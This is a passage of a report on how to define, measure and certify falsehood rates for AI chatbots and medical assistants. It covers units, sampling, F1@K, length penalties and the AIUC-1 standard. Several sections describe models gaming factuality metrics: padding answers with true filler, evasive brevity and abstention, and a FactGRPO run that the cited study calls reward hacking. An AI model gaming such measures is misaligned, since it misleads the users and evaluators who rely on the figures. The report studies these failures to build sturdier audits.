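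Surveys would work less well for falsehoods. Court documents published by the Molly Rose Foundation (2024) include a survey question about whether users had ever seen anything "false or misleading" on Instagram. A survey would miss the falsehoods that users believed, because they would not know to report them, so an auditor has to check what users received.

### A rate belongs to a population of uses

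Suppose a model gives faulty answers to 8% of factual questions and 1% of other requests. If factual questions make up 20% of requests, the overall rate is 2.4%. At a law firm where they make up 70%, the same model has a rate of 5.9%. A certificate that gives only one of these figures would mislead some readers unless it specifies the mix of requests.

OpenAI's August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 uses three prompt sets: conversations that involve many facts, conversations in which users flagged errors by earlier models, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The card gives error rates per claim and per response, but OpenAI warns that these rates "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how often errors occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra uses only conversations with user-flagged errors. It measures whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats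 the error that the user flagged.

| Test | What a low rate would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-heavy conversations | A limit for that kind of conversation, if the sample is representative | The rate across all use |
| High-stakes questions | A limit for similarly difficult questions in those fields | The rate for other subjects |
| User-flagged conversations, any error | Good performance where earlier models failed | The rate in conversations that nobody flagged |
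| User-flagged conversations, same error | A claim that the model rarely repeats known errors | How many new errors it makes |

Hard prompts can still help certify an upper limit. If a model states falsehoods in fewer than 2% of responses to questions harder than those its users ask, it will probably do better in ordinary use. But the questions have to be hard for the model being tested. Questions that users flagged were hard for earlier models, and a new model may have different weaknesses.

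This kind of selection can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Users flag the old model's errors, and a tester then asks both models those questions. If the old model repeats its mistakes, it gets every question wrong, while the new model gets about 10% wrong. The error rate appears to have fallen by 90%, although the models are equally reliable. This effect probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because its error rates fell by roughly 60% on all three prompt sets.

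Even a relative improvement depends on the population of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. A result at one setting also may not hold at another. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were particularly large when the models had very little time to reason.

OpenAI sensibly tests on hard prompts, which make differences between good models easier to detect. But a certifier that wants a rate for ordinary use needs a random sample of ordinary responses at the settings people use. It also has to repeat the audit when use changes. If a chatbot gained millions of users who mostly asked about tax, its falsehood rate could rise even though the model was the same.

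## Testing the definition against padding and evasive brevity

A falsehood rate can also fall without the model becoming more truthful, because the developer controls how much the model writes. Padding responses with easy truths lowers the rate per claim, and shortening responses lowers the rate per response. The table shows the effect of both on the example audit, which has three false claims out of 40 before either change.

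| Change | Pooled claim rate | Response-average rate | Any-falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 11.25% | 50% |
| 40 true filler claims, ten in each response | 3/80 = 3.75% | 4.2% | 50% |
| 40 true filler claims, all in response C | 3/80 = 3.75% | 2.4% | 50% |
| One claim per response, each with a 7.5% chance of being false | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| "I don't know" in place of B and C | 0% | 0% | 0% |

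A filler claim is a true claim that doesn't help answer the question, such as "bridges let people cross rivers" in a response about when a bridge opened. Filler enlarges the denominator, so adding 40 such claims halves the pooled claim rate, and adding 111 would bring it under 2%. The response-average rate falls further if all the padding goes into C, which is short and has the most errors. Padding doesn't change the any-falsehood rate, because adding true claims to a response doesn't remove its false ones.

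Brevity lowers the share of faulty responses. If the model made only one claim per response, and its claims were no more reliable than they are now, an average of 7.5% of responses would be faulty instead of 50%. Refusing to answer B's and C's questions would remove every falsehood. The person who asked C's question would be better off without a critical falsehood, but the person who asked B's would lose 19 true claims because of one minor error.

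### Padding on purpose

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two old models to pad biographies. They wrote a few samples by hand, some full of trivial facts and others repeating easy ones, and generated training data from them. They then used FActScore to measure the share of supported claims in the models' biographies.

| Model | FActScore | FActScore with their filter |
|---|---|---|
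| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

With padding, GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, scored 28 points higher than the ordinary Mistral model. In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half the supported claims in a set of biographies and added padding, and the falsified versions could score higher than the originals.

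### Five training methods on one model

Few developers would train a model to write nonsense, but a badly chosen reward can push it in the same direction. The best evidence comes from the five training methods that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- FLAME trains the model to prefer responses with a higher share of supported claims.
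- FactAlign labels whole responses and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.
- FactGRPO pays a reward based on the numbers of supported and total claims.
- KnowRL rewards right answers to short questions and gives a smaller reward for declining.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds the estimate to the prompt, and rewards answers that match a short answer key.

The researchers tested every version on 495 biography requests, 253 general instructions that call for facts, 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions. For the longer answers, a language model also judged whether each claim VeriScore checked was relevant to the request. The table covers the 490 biographies in the final comparison. "Precision" is the share of claims the search results supported, averaged over responses.

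| Version | Claims per response | Supported claims per response | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Across the four tests, only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's, both on biographies. FactGRPO had a very small gain after the relevance filter, and FAITH had higher filtered precision because it wrote almost nothing.

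The versions that wrote at length included filler claims in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, an early FactGRPO version wrote that it had no information and then explained what garden designers do. That response received a factuality reward of 0.93. The main term of the reward is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, so a response with nine supported claims out of ten scores 9/11, or 0.82. Adding ten true filler claims would raise this to 19/21, or 0.90. The reward, introduced in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), also includes a term for relevance and overall quality to guard against this, but that term adds at most 0.1 in the released settings.

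The study calls this reward hacking. It shows clearly that filler raises the reward, but less clearly that training increased filler. Only 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the bottom of the range, and the run used about a tenth of the original training steps. The general instructions provide some evidence of harm, where relevance filtering cut precision by 11 to 15 points, compared with 4 to 7 on biographies. FactGRPO lost the most, falling from the highest precision among the versions that wrote at length (62.4%) to tied for lowest (47.1%), although these versions did not differ significantly from the untrained model.

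### Precision from saying almost nothing

FAITH's average biography was three words long, compared with 274 for the untrained model, probably because FAITH was trained on short answers to quiz questions. FAITH's short answers weren't more trustworthy. On SimpleQA, it never abstained and got 95% of the questions wrong. The untrained model got only 15% wrong because it abstained on 81%.

FAITH's precision on the general instructions was 0.101 when responses without claims scored zero, and 0.781 when they were excluded. The ratio implies that about 87% of its responses contained no claims. Excluding such responses is sensible when the user wanted a poem, but here it would have put FAITH well ahead of every other version. A certificate that excludes responses without claims therefore has to include how many there were, and how many of them were replies to factual questions.

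The released version of KnowRL, built on a different small model, improved its score by abstaining. The researchers gave it and its starting model 500 SimpleQA questions:

| | Starting model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 51 | 465 |
| Right | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Right, as a share of those attempted | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The accuracy figure nearly tripled while the number of right answers fell from nine to two. But users would also have received 407 fewer wrong answers, and a model that can answer only 2% of the questions correctly should almost always abstain. The score is therefore misleading only if the abstentions go unreported.

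### Filtering out irrelevant and repeated claims

The obvious remedy for padding is to remove filler before counting claims. Jiang and colleagues' filter gives each claim a weight of −log p, where p is its estimated probability given only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person. A claim with a 99% probability gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a 0.1% probability gets 6.9. The filter then keeps the highest-weight set of claims in which no claim follows from another. This removes repeats as well as trivia, and in their tests padding no longer improved scores.

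The filter uses small language models to classify whether one claim follows from another, and Jiang and colleagues do not promise that it stops every kind of padding. The filter also measures how surprising a claim is, not how useful. An obscure fact about Diego Suarez's namesake would pass, so a relevance check is still needed.

Relevance checks also make mistakes. In the study of training methods, among claims on which the two human labellers agreed, 99% of those the automatic check kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so the drops in precision after filtering are upper limits. Song and colleagues had earlier complained that SAFE, another automatic fact-checker, also discarded checkable claims. If a filter removed all 40 filler claims from the padded example audit along with ten useful true ones, the pooled claim rate would be 3/30, or 10%, instead of 7.5%.

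A certifier also shouldn't let the filter remove falsehoods. If the filter discarded the minor error in B as irrelevant, the rate would drop to 2/39, or 5.1%, and models could state off-topic falsehoods without raising their rate. People can recheck a sample of the claims it removes.

Certifiers can test whether padding affects the whole scoring system before they use it. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a simple method of appending neutral phrases to a summary and seeing if its score rises. One of the phrases merely asserts that the summary entails information in the document.

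### F1@K

Many researchers use F1@K to stop models from scoring well with very short answers. It combines precision with a measure of whether the response contains enough supported claims. For a response with T claims, S of them supported:

precision P = S/T

recall R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the tested models' responses. The median in the example audit is nine, which gives these scores if every true claim counts as supported:

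| Response | True claims | F1@9 | F1@9 with ten true filler claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| B | 19 of 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| D | 13 of 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.69 | 0.98 |

F1@K gives one-word answers low scores. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its F1@20 was about 0.04, against 0.37 for the untrained model. But F1@K makes padding more rewarding, because true filler raises both precision and recall until the response reaches K. It also penalises short answers that are complete. Response A is entirely true and may be all the user needed, yet it scores below C, which contains a critical falsehood.

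The choice of K matters too. The study of training methods rescored one set of biographies with values of K taken from different groups of models:

| K | Untrained | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The order of the models stays the same, so F1@K may be good enough for a ranking. But the choice of K can change whether a model meets a certificate's fixed limit. With a limit of 0.4, the untrained model would pass at K = 5 and fail at K = 14. The lowest K came from a group that included five versions of FAITH, whose short answers lowered the median. A developer could lower K in the same way by entering several terse models.

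Researchers don't agree on what K counts. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower than the median of all claims. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls fixed targets of this kind "inherently brittle", because the behaviour of other models doesn't show how many facts a good answer needs.

### Adjusting for length

A different approach is to charge for length directly. OpenAI does this for HealthBench, its family of tests in which graders score answers to health questions against lists of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and estimated how much length alone raised the score. The adjustment is linear:

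adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The value of c depends on the test. On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty for 500 extra characters is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 2,894 characters, and OpenAI adjusts its score from 56.6 to 54.0. OpenAI publishes both scores and the average length.

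The adjustment can change which model scores highest. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters. Working back from the adjusted figures gives it a raw score of about 42, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 39 and Claude Opus 5 at 38. After adjustment it scored 25, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41 and Claude Opus 5 scored 32.

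The size of the length penalty can also determine whether training appears to have worked. In *MeditronFO* (2026), extra medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points while its average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. A penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters reduced the gain to 4.6 points. The rate OpenAI uses for HealthBench, 2.99 points per 500 characters, would have eliminated it. Neither rate is clearly right for this model, because OpenAI estimated both from its own models.

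Developers respond to the length penalty, sometimes usefully. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system made of several AI agents that was instructed to "cut verbosity, never content", with drug doses and warning signs listed among the things to keep. Its average answer fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. But the penalty formula by itself would also give a blank answer 15.7 extra points on HealthBench Hard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) limits this problem by keeping any response with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is.

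Length adjustment suits a quality score better than a falsehood rate. Padding can lower the pooled claim rate, while longer responses tend to have a higher any-falsehood rate, so the two rates would need corrections in opposite directions. An adjusted rate would also no longer be a share of claims or responses. It seems better to publish the unadjusted rate with the response length beside it.

### Measuring what a response leaves out

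Training for truthfulness alone can make a model give less information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with different mixtures of two rewards, one for covering a checklist of verified facts and one for making claims likely to be true. Precision and recall in the table come from LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers, and the win rate, which reflects an AI judge's assessment of overall quality, comes from another, LongFact.

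| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |

The truthfulness reward produced by far the highest precision, but recall fell by almost half and the win rate collapsed. On LongFact and a third benchmark, however, recall stayed slightly above the starting model's.

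A minimum-information rule can detect missing content. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) notes that a short, evasive response can score high on factuality, so AI judges first decide whether each response sufficiently addresses the request. Its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the rule and marks responses that fail it as inaccurate. The rule is an easy way to catch empty answers, but a developer can aim for answers that barely pass. An honest "I don't know" would also count as inaccurate, so a falsehood certificate should report these failures separately from false statements.

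Another option is to subtract the number of claims in a reference answer from the number in the response. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used this measure of verbosity in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, which tested 11 models on questions about British government services. They also used the reference count as K for F1@K. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 17 extra claims and Gemini 3 Flash averaged five. The measure is easy to understand, but it counts a useful warning the same as filler. Averaging can also hide both padding and brevity, since a response with 20 claims too many and another with 20 too few average to zero.

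Omitting an important fact lowers a response's importance-weighted recall more than omitting a minor one. To compute this recall, Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and have an AI judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them into an importance score. The recall is the total importance of the facts the response covers, divided by the total importance of all the extracted facts.

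Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the reference facts are the maximum dose (importance 1), a dangerous interaction (0.75) and the year of approval (0.25). A response that omits only the dose covers two of the three facts, or 67%, but its weighted recall is 50%. Adding general filler doesn't raise the recall, because filler matches none of the reference facts.

Recall against a list of facts is the best completeness measure in principle, but it depends on the quality of the list. On biographies, Jafari and colleagues found that the retrieved documents supported 13% of GPT-4o-mini's claims. Most of the tested models' claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, which suggests that the documents left out a lot. A model can also raise its recall by including every fact that might be on the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the most claims on LongFact and had the highest recall there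 (44%) but the lowest precision (29%).

### One score or several figures

A single combined score lets buyers rank models and stops developers from advertising whichever of several figures looks best. It also makes some tricks pointless, as FAITH's F1@K shows.

The completeness benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which gives half credit for partial matches, is one of the more careful examples. Its score for a group of checklist items is:

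(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The overall score gives 60% of the weight to essential items, 30% to valuable ones and 10% to background, so a response can't make up for a missing essential fact with a long list of minor ones. An error lowers the score more than an omission does, which is right for a test of reliability.

As with AA-Omniscience's net score, though, a buyer can't work out from this score how often the model states falsehoods. A response that meets nine items and contradicts one gets 7/11, as does one that meets seven, omits four and contradicts none. A false claim about something that isn't on the checklist doesn't lower the score. Any combined score also requires weighting truth against completeness, and a student looking for ideas would choose a different weighting from a pharmacist checking a dose.

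Separate figures are therefore better for a certificate. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* recommends publishing claim counts and abstention rates alongside relevance-aware scores, and warns that automatic scores alone "should not certify a system's factual reliability". A combined score could still help buyers rank models that already meet the falsehood limit.

To see what the extra figures add, suppose a reviewer lists 20 key facts that full answers to the example audit's four questions would contain. The original responses give 16 of them, including seven in A and D.

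| Change | Claims per response | Responses that abstain | Key facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 40 true filler claims | 20 | 0% | 80% |
| One claim per response | 1 | 0% | At most 20% |
| "I don't know" in place of B and C | 3.75 | 50% | 35% |

Padding doubles the number of claims without adding key facts, and brevity sharply reduces completeness. No single extra figure is enough to report. For example, if the model refused B and C and added 25 filler claims to A and D, it would still average ten claims per response, and all its falsehood rates would be zero. Only the abstention rate of 50% and completeness of 35% would show that half the users had received no answer.

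## Writing the definition into a certificate

A certifier has to put all these rules into one document before anyone labels a claim. The rules will differ between products, because an error that is harmless in one can be dangerous in another.

### A specification for two products

The table gives completed specifications for two invented products, a general chatbot and an assistant that answers health questions from the British public. The limits are also invented, because a definition can't determine how much error is acceptable.

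| Decision | General chatbot | Medical assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Random sample of a month's English responses at default settings | Random sample of a month's sessions with UK adults, plus a separate set of emergency questions | Buyers want to know about ordinary use, but emergencies are too rare to show up in a random sample |
| Unit of the main rate | Responses that state facts | Sessions that state facts | Chatbot users often act on one answer, while patients may describe symptoms over several turns before deciding what to do |
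| Statements that count | Facts, including those inside opinions and reports of the model's own actions | The same, plus every treatment instruction, read as a claim that the treatment is safe and suitable | Patients follow instructions as readily as they believe statements |
| Splitting | One claim per name, number, date, place or relation | The same, but a dose stays with its frequency and patient group | Nobody can judge "500 mg" without knowing who takes it and how often |
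| Refusals | Outside the rate, with their share published | The same, with a separate share for emergencies | A refusal isn't false, but it can delay urgent care |
| Hedged claims | Outside the main rate, with their share and accuracy published | Ignore the hedge if a listed source settles the claim | A model that can look up a dose has no reason to guess |
| Uncheckable claims | At most 5% | At most 1% | Much local history is hard to trace, but medical advice should have a source |
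| Misleading responses | Separate limit, with ordinary users as judges | Separate limit, with judges who have no medical training | A doctor might mentally supply a missing warning |
| Standard of truth | Ranked list of web sources with a cutoff date | Current drug label, then national guidelines, with two clinicians and a third to break ties | A short list would leave most of a chatbot's claims unsettled |
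| Severity | Every falsehood counts | Only material falsehoods count in the main rate, with separate limits for critical ones and for all falsehoods | A wrong date in a drug's history shouldn't count the same as a wrong dose |
| Main limit | 5% of responses | 1% of sessions | Medical errors can do more harm |

The example audit would fail both specifications with a main rate of 50%. For the chatbot, this is the share of responses that are faulty, two of four (B and C). For the medical assistant, it is the share of sessions that contain a material falsehood, one of two (session 2). If all the false content in the audit had been minor, the chatbot's rate would still be 50%, but the medical assistant's would be zero.

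### What each certificate could print

The chatbot's certificate could honestly print this sentence:

> In October 2026, fewer than 5% of the English-language responses in which Model X 3.1 stated facts contained an unhedged claim that the listed evidence contradicted.

"Model X is over 99% accurate" would be shorter but misleading. If every response contains ten claims, and 5% of responses contain exactly one false claim, then only 0.5% of claims are false. The slogan would be true of claims, but a buyer might expect an error in one answer in a hundred when the true figure was about one in twenty. The slogan also leaves out how many questions the model refused.

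The medical assistant's sentence is longer:

> In October 2026, fewer than 1% of the UK adult sessions in which Assistant Y 2.0 stated facts contained a claim that the listed medical sources contradicted and that was likely to affect what the user did.

Shortening this to "Assistant Y gives safe medical advice 99% of the time" would be misleading. An answer about chest pain could make only accurate claims and still be unsafe because it never tells the user to call an ambulance. That omission counts as a misleading response, and misleading responses have their own limit.

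Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical summaries for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General found that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any violation, but the settlement requires it to disclose "the meaning or definition" of any accuracy metric it advertises, according to the law firm Troutman (2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that a check by an outside auditor can replace disclosure.

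The state quoted the figure without a unit. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per claim and each summary had 20 claims, there could have been almost 1,080.

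### The example audit under lenient and strict rules

Suppose two auditors agree on the evidence for every statement in the example audit, and both leave out the two opinions. The lenient auditor counts uncheckable claims as not false, never counts a hedged claim as an error, and accepts the misleading statement in A because it is literally true. The strict auditor counts the uncheckable claims and the misleading statement as false, and judges hedged claims as if they were unhedged.

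The table changes one lenient rule at a time. The denominator stays at 48 throughout.

| Change to the lenient rules | Statements affected | Pooled claim rate | Response-average rate | Any-falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3/48 = 6.25% | 11.1% | 50% |
| Uncheckable claims count as false | 3 in B | 6/48 = 12.5% | 14.3% | 50% |
| Hedges make no difference | 2 in D | 5/48 = 10.4% | 14.0% | 75% |
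| The misleading statement counts as false | 1 in A | 4/48 = 8.3% | 19.4% | 75% |
| All three (strict rules) | 6 in A, B and D | 9/48 = 18.75% | 25.6% | 100% |

The strict rules triple the pooled rate and double the any-falsehood rate for the same text. With a 10% limit on the pooled rate, the model would pass one audit and fail the other.

The rule on uncheckable claims changes the pooled rate most, by 6.25 percentage points, because it affects the most statements. It doesn't change the any-falsehood rate. The single misleading statement in A has the smallest effect on the pooled rate and the largest on the response-average rate. A certifier therefore has to choose the unit before it can tell which scoring rule needs the most care.

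The choice of unit affects the rate more than all three rules combined. Under the lenient rules, counting responses instead of claims raises the rate from 6.25% to 50%, and counting sessions raises it to 100%.

These results don't cover the full range either. A lenient auditor who also ignored minor errors would report a falsehood rate of 2/48 (4.2%) for claims and 25% for responses. The rules' order of importance could also change with a different model. For example, the rule on hedges would matter far more than it does here if the model hedged most of its claims.

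### Four checks before adoption

To test the specification, two teams should first apply it to the same raw responses and see whether they get the same count. Giving them a shared list of claims would hide disagreements about how to split responses into claims. They should work only from the written specification, without asking its writers what they meant.

Two teams can report the same totals without agreeing on which claims are false. One team might find the errors in B and C, while another misses B's error and wrongly marks a claim in D as false. Both would report that 7.5% of claims are false and 50% of responses contain a false claim. Overall agreement can also be misleading when falsehoods are rare. Suppose each team marks 20 of 1,000 claims false, but only ten are the same. The teams agree on 98% of all claims, but on only ten of the 30 that either team marked false. The certifier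 should publish both figures.

*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests measuring agreement between graders. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, which arguably include tests of a falsehood rate, but its advice on grading applies equally well to both.

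The certifier should also test whether a worse model can get a better result. To do this, the certifier can edit saved responses in ways that leave users worse off, or no better off, and rescore them. This table shows the results for the example audit under the chatbot specification.

| Edit | Any-falsehood rate (50% before) | Figure that gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Uncheckable inventions replace C's two false claims | 25% | Uncheckable claims: 7.0% to 11.6% |
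| Misleading truths replace C's two false claims | 25% | Misleading responses with no false claim: 25% to 50% |
| The model refuses B's question | 33% | Refusals: 0% to 25% |
| C's three true claims become false | 50% | Pooled claim rate: 7.5% to 15% |
| B's minor error becomes critical | 50% | Responses with a material falsehood: 25% to 50% |

None of the edits raises the main rate, and three lower it. The specification can still pass this check if those three also worsen another figure whose limit is tight enough to rule them out. A 15% limit on uncheckable claims, for example, would be too loose, because a developer could replace C's falsehoods with uncheckable inventions and stay within it.

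For the third check, the certifier rewrites responses without changing their content and sees whether the rate changes. It can merge sentences, turn a paragraph into a list, or move a fact into a subordinate clause. The number of claims may change slightly, but the any-falsehood rate should not. If the extractor missed B's error in a subordinate clause, that rate would fall from 50% to 25%, and developers could learn to put doubtful facts there. The rewrites have to keep every hedge, because removing "probably" changes the claim.

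Finally, the certifier has to fix every rule before labelling starts. Otherwise, someone who already knows the result could choose between 6.25% and 18.75% by deciding how to label a few "unclear" cases. To find gaps in the rules, the certifier should run a pilot on responses that won't be in the audit, then revise the text and publish a dated version. If a new kind of case comes up during labelling, the auditor should record it, apply a default written in advance, and report how much the result would change under the alternative. Any better rule can wait for the next version.

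### What to publish, and when comparison breaks

For the example audit, the chatbot's certificate would need these figures beside the main rate of 50%:

| Figure | Example audit |
|---|---|
| Responses with a material falsehood | 25% |
| Responses with a critical falsehood | 25% |
| Misleading responses with no false claim | 25% |
| Sessions with a falsehood | 100% |
| False claims, as a share of plain claims | 7.5% |
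| Plain claims per response | 10 |
| Uncheckable claims, as a share of plain and uncheckable claims | 7.0% |
| Hedged claims, as a share of plain and hedged claims | 9%, half with false content |
| Refusals | 0% |
| Key facts given | 80% |

This is too much for a label, but it fits on a single page provided with the label. The page should also give the product's version and settings, the mix of requests, the number of responses without claims, the date of the evidence and the agreement between graders. It can link to the full specification and the log of rulings.

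A new model version needs a new audit, but buyers can still compare the results if the definition stays the same. If the definition changes, they can't compare the results, even for the same model. Suppose last year's model scored 6.25% under lenient rules, and the same responses would score 18.75% under strict ones. If this year's model scores 15% under the strict rules, it is better than last year's, but a buyer comparing 15% with 6.25% would think it was much worse.

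The certifier should keep the old responses and rescore them whenever it changes a rule. If any published figure changes, the new certificates are not comparable with the old ones, and the certifier should publish the old model's result under both versions of the rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers that distinguish major design changes from small adjustments and bug fixes. For a certificate, any change that alters a published figure should count as major, however small the edit.

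Rescoring old outputs under a new definition can't always make the old and new rates comparable. If the new definition covers tax questions and the old sample contained none, the certifier would have to test the old model again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it.

### AIUC-1 against the list of decisions

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a useful scheme to test because it has specific requirements on hallucination.

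Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has partnered with AIUC on a certification. In November, the financial software company BlackLine announced that it had earned AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, reproduces the standard's requirements. Companies must have safeguards against hallucinated outputs, appoint outside experts to test for such outputs at least every three months, and have a plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss. The table compares these requirements with the decisions needed to define a falsehood rate.

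| Decision | What AIUC-1 requires or suggests |
|---|---|
| Population of uses | An identified system, with a test scope based on the company's own list of risks |
| Unit | None specified for hallucination tests |
| Statements that count | "Hallucinated outputs", with no counting rule |
| Doubtful cases | Flags for uncertain answers, but no rule for scoring them |
| Standard of truth | Citations and checks on source reliability, but no rule for deciding what is false |
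| Weights | Severity levels that the company sets to suit its context and risk tolerance |
| Aggregation and limit | No formula or pass mark for hallucination tests |

myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* describes the typical evidence as an outside evaluator's report on the risks tested, the method, the findings and the fixes. Two certified companies could therefore both have good reports and still have measured different things. One might count false claims, while the other counts answers that its own documents don't support.

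This flexibility is defensible because a coding agent and an insurance agent make different kinds of errors, and a universal limit might suit neither. AIUC-1 is mainly a standard for safeguards and testing, so it would be unfair to fault it for not certifying a falsehood rate. The certificate is not evidence of a particular falsehood rate, and AIUC warns that neither certification nor assurance guarantees safety.

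The flexibility is riskier because the company under assessment makes many of the choices. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses both the agent to certify and the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed.

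AIUC-1 could support a falsehood rate with fairly small changes. The quarterly hallucination report could include a completed specification, fixed before testing, and the resulting figures. But the standard suggests limiting public disclosure of technical details, including performance metrics, to avoid helping attackers. It could make an exception for falsehood figures, since a company could publish them without revealing its model's architecture or security settings.

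AIUC's advice on keeping records is stronger. It suggests that an assurance record identify the system's configuration, the version of the criteria, and the date and scope of testing. It also lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including new models, prompts, information sources and customer groups. A falsehood certificate could include that list almost unchanged.

Other schemes certify something different or test something narrower. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026, according to DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The certification assesses how healthcare organisations govern AI and doesn't cover individual products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. A hospital could therefore be certified while using a medical assistant whose falsehood rate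 nobody had measured.

A Singapore test described by AI Verify Foundation (2025) was closer to a falsehood audit. The testing firm Verify AI tested an insurer's public road-safety chatbot with questions that a language model had generated from the chatbot's own knowledge base. It also tested for consistency and refusals. The chatbot's answers can be checked against the knowledge base, but the test doesn't show how the chatbot responds when a driver asks about something the knowledge base doesn't cover. A certificate based on this test would therefore have to be limited to questions the knowledge base can answer.
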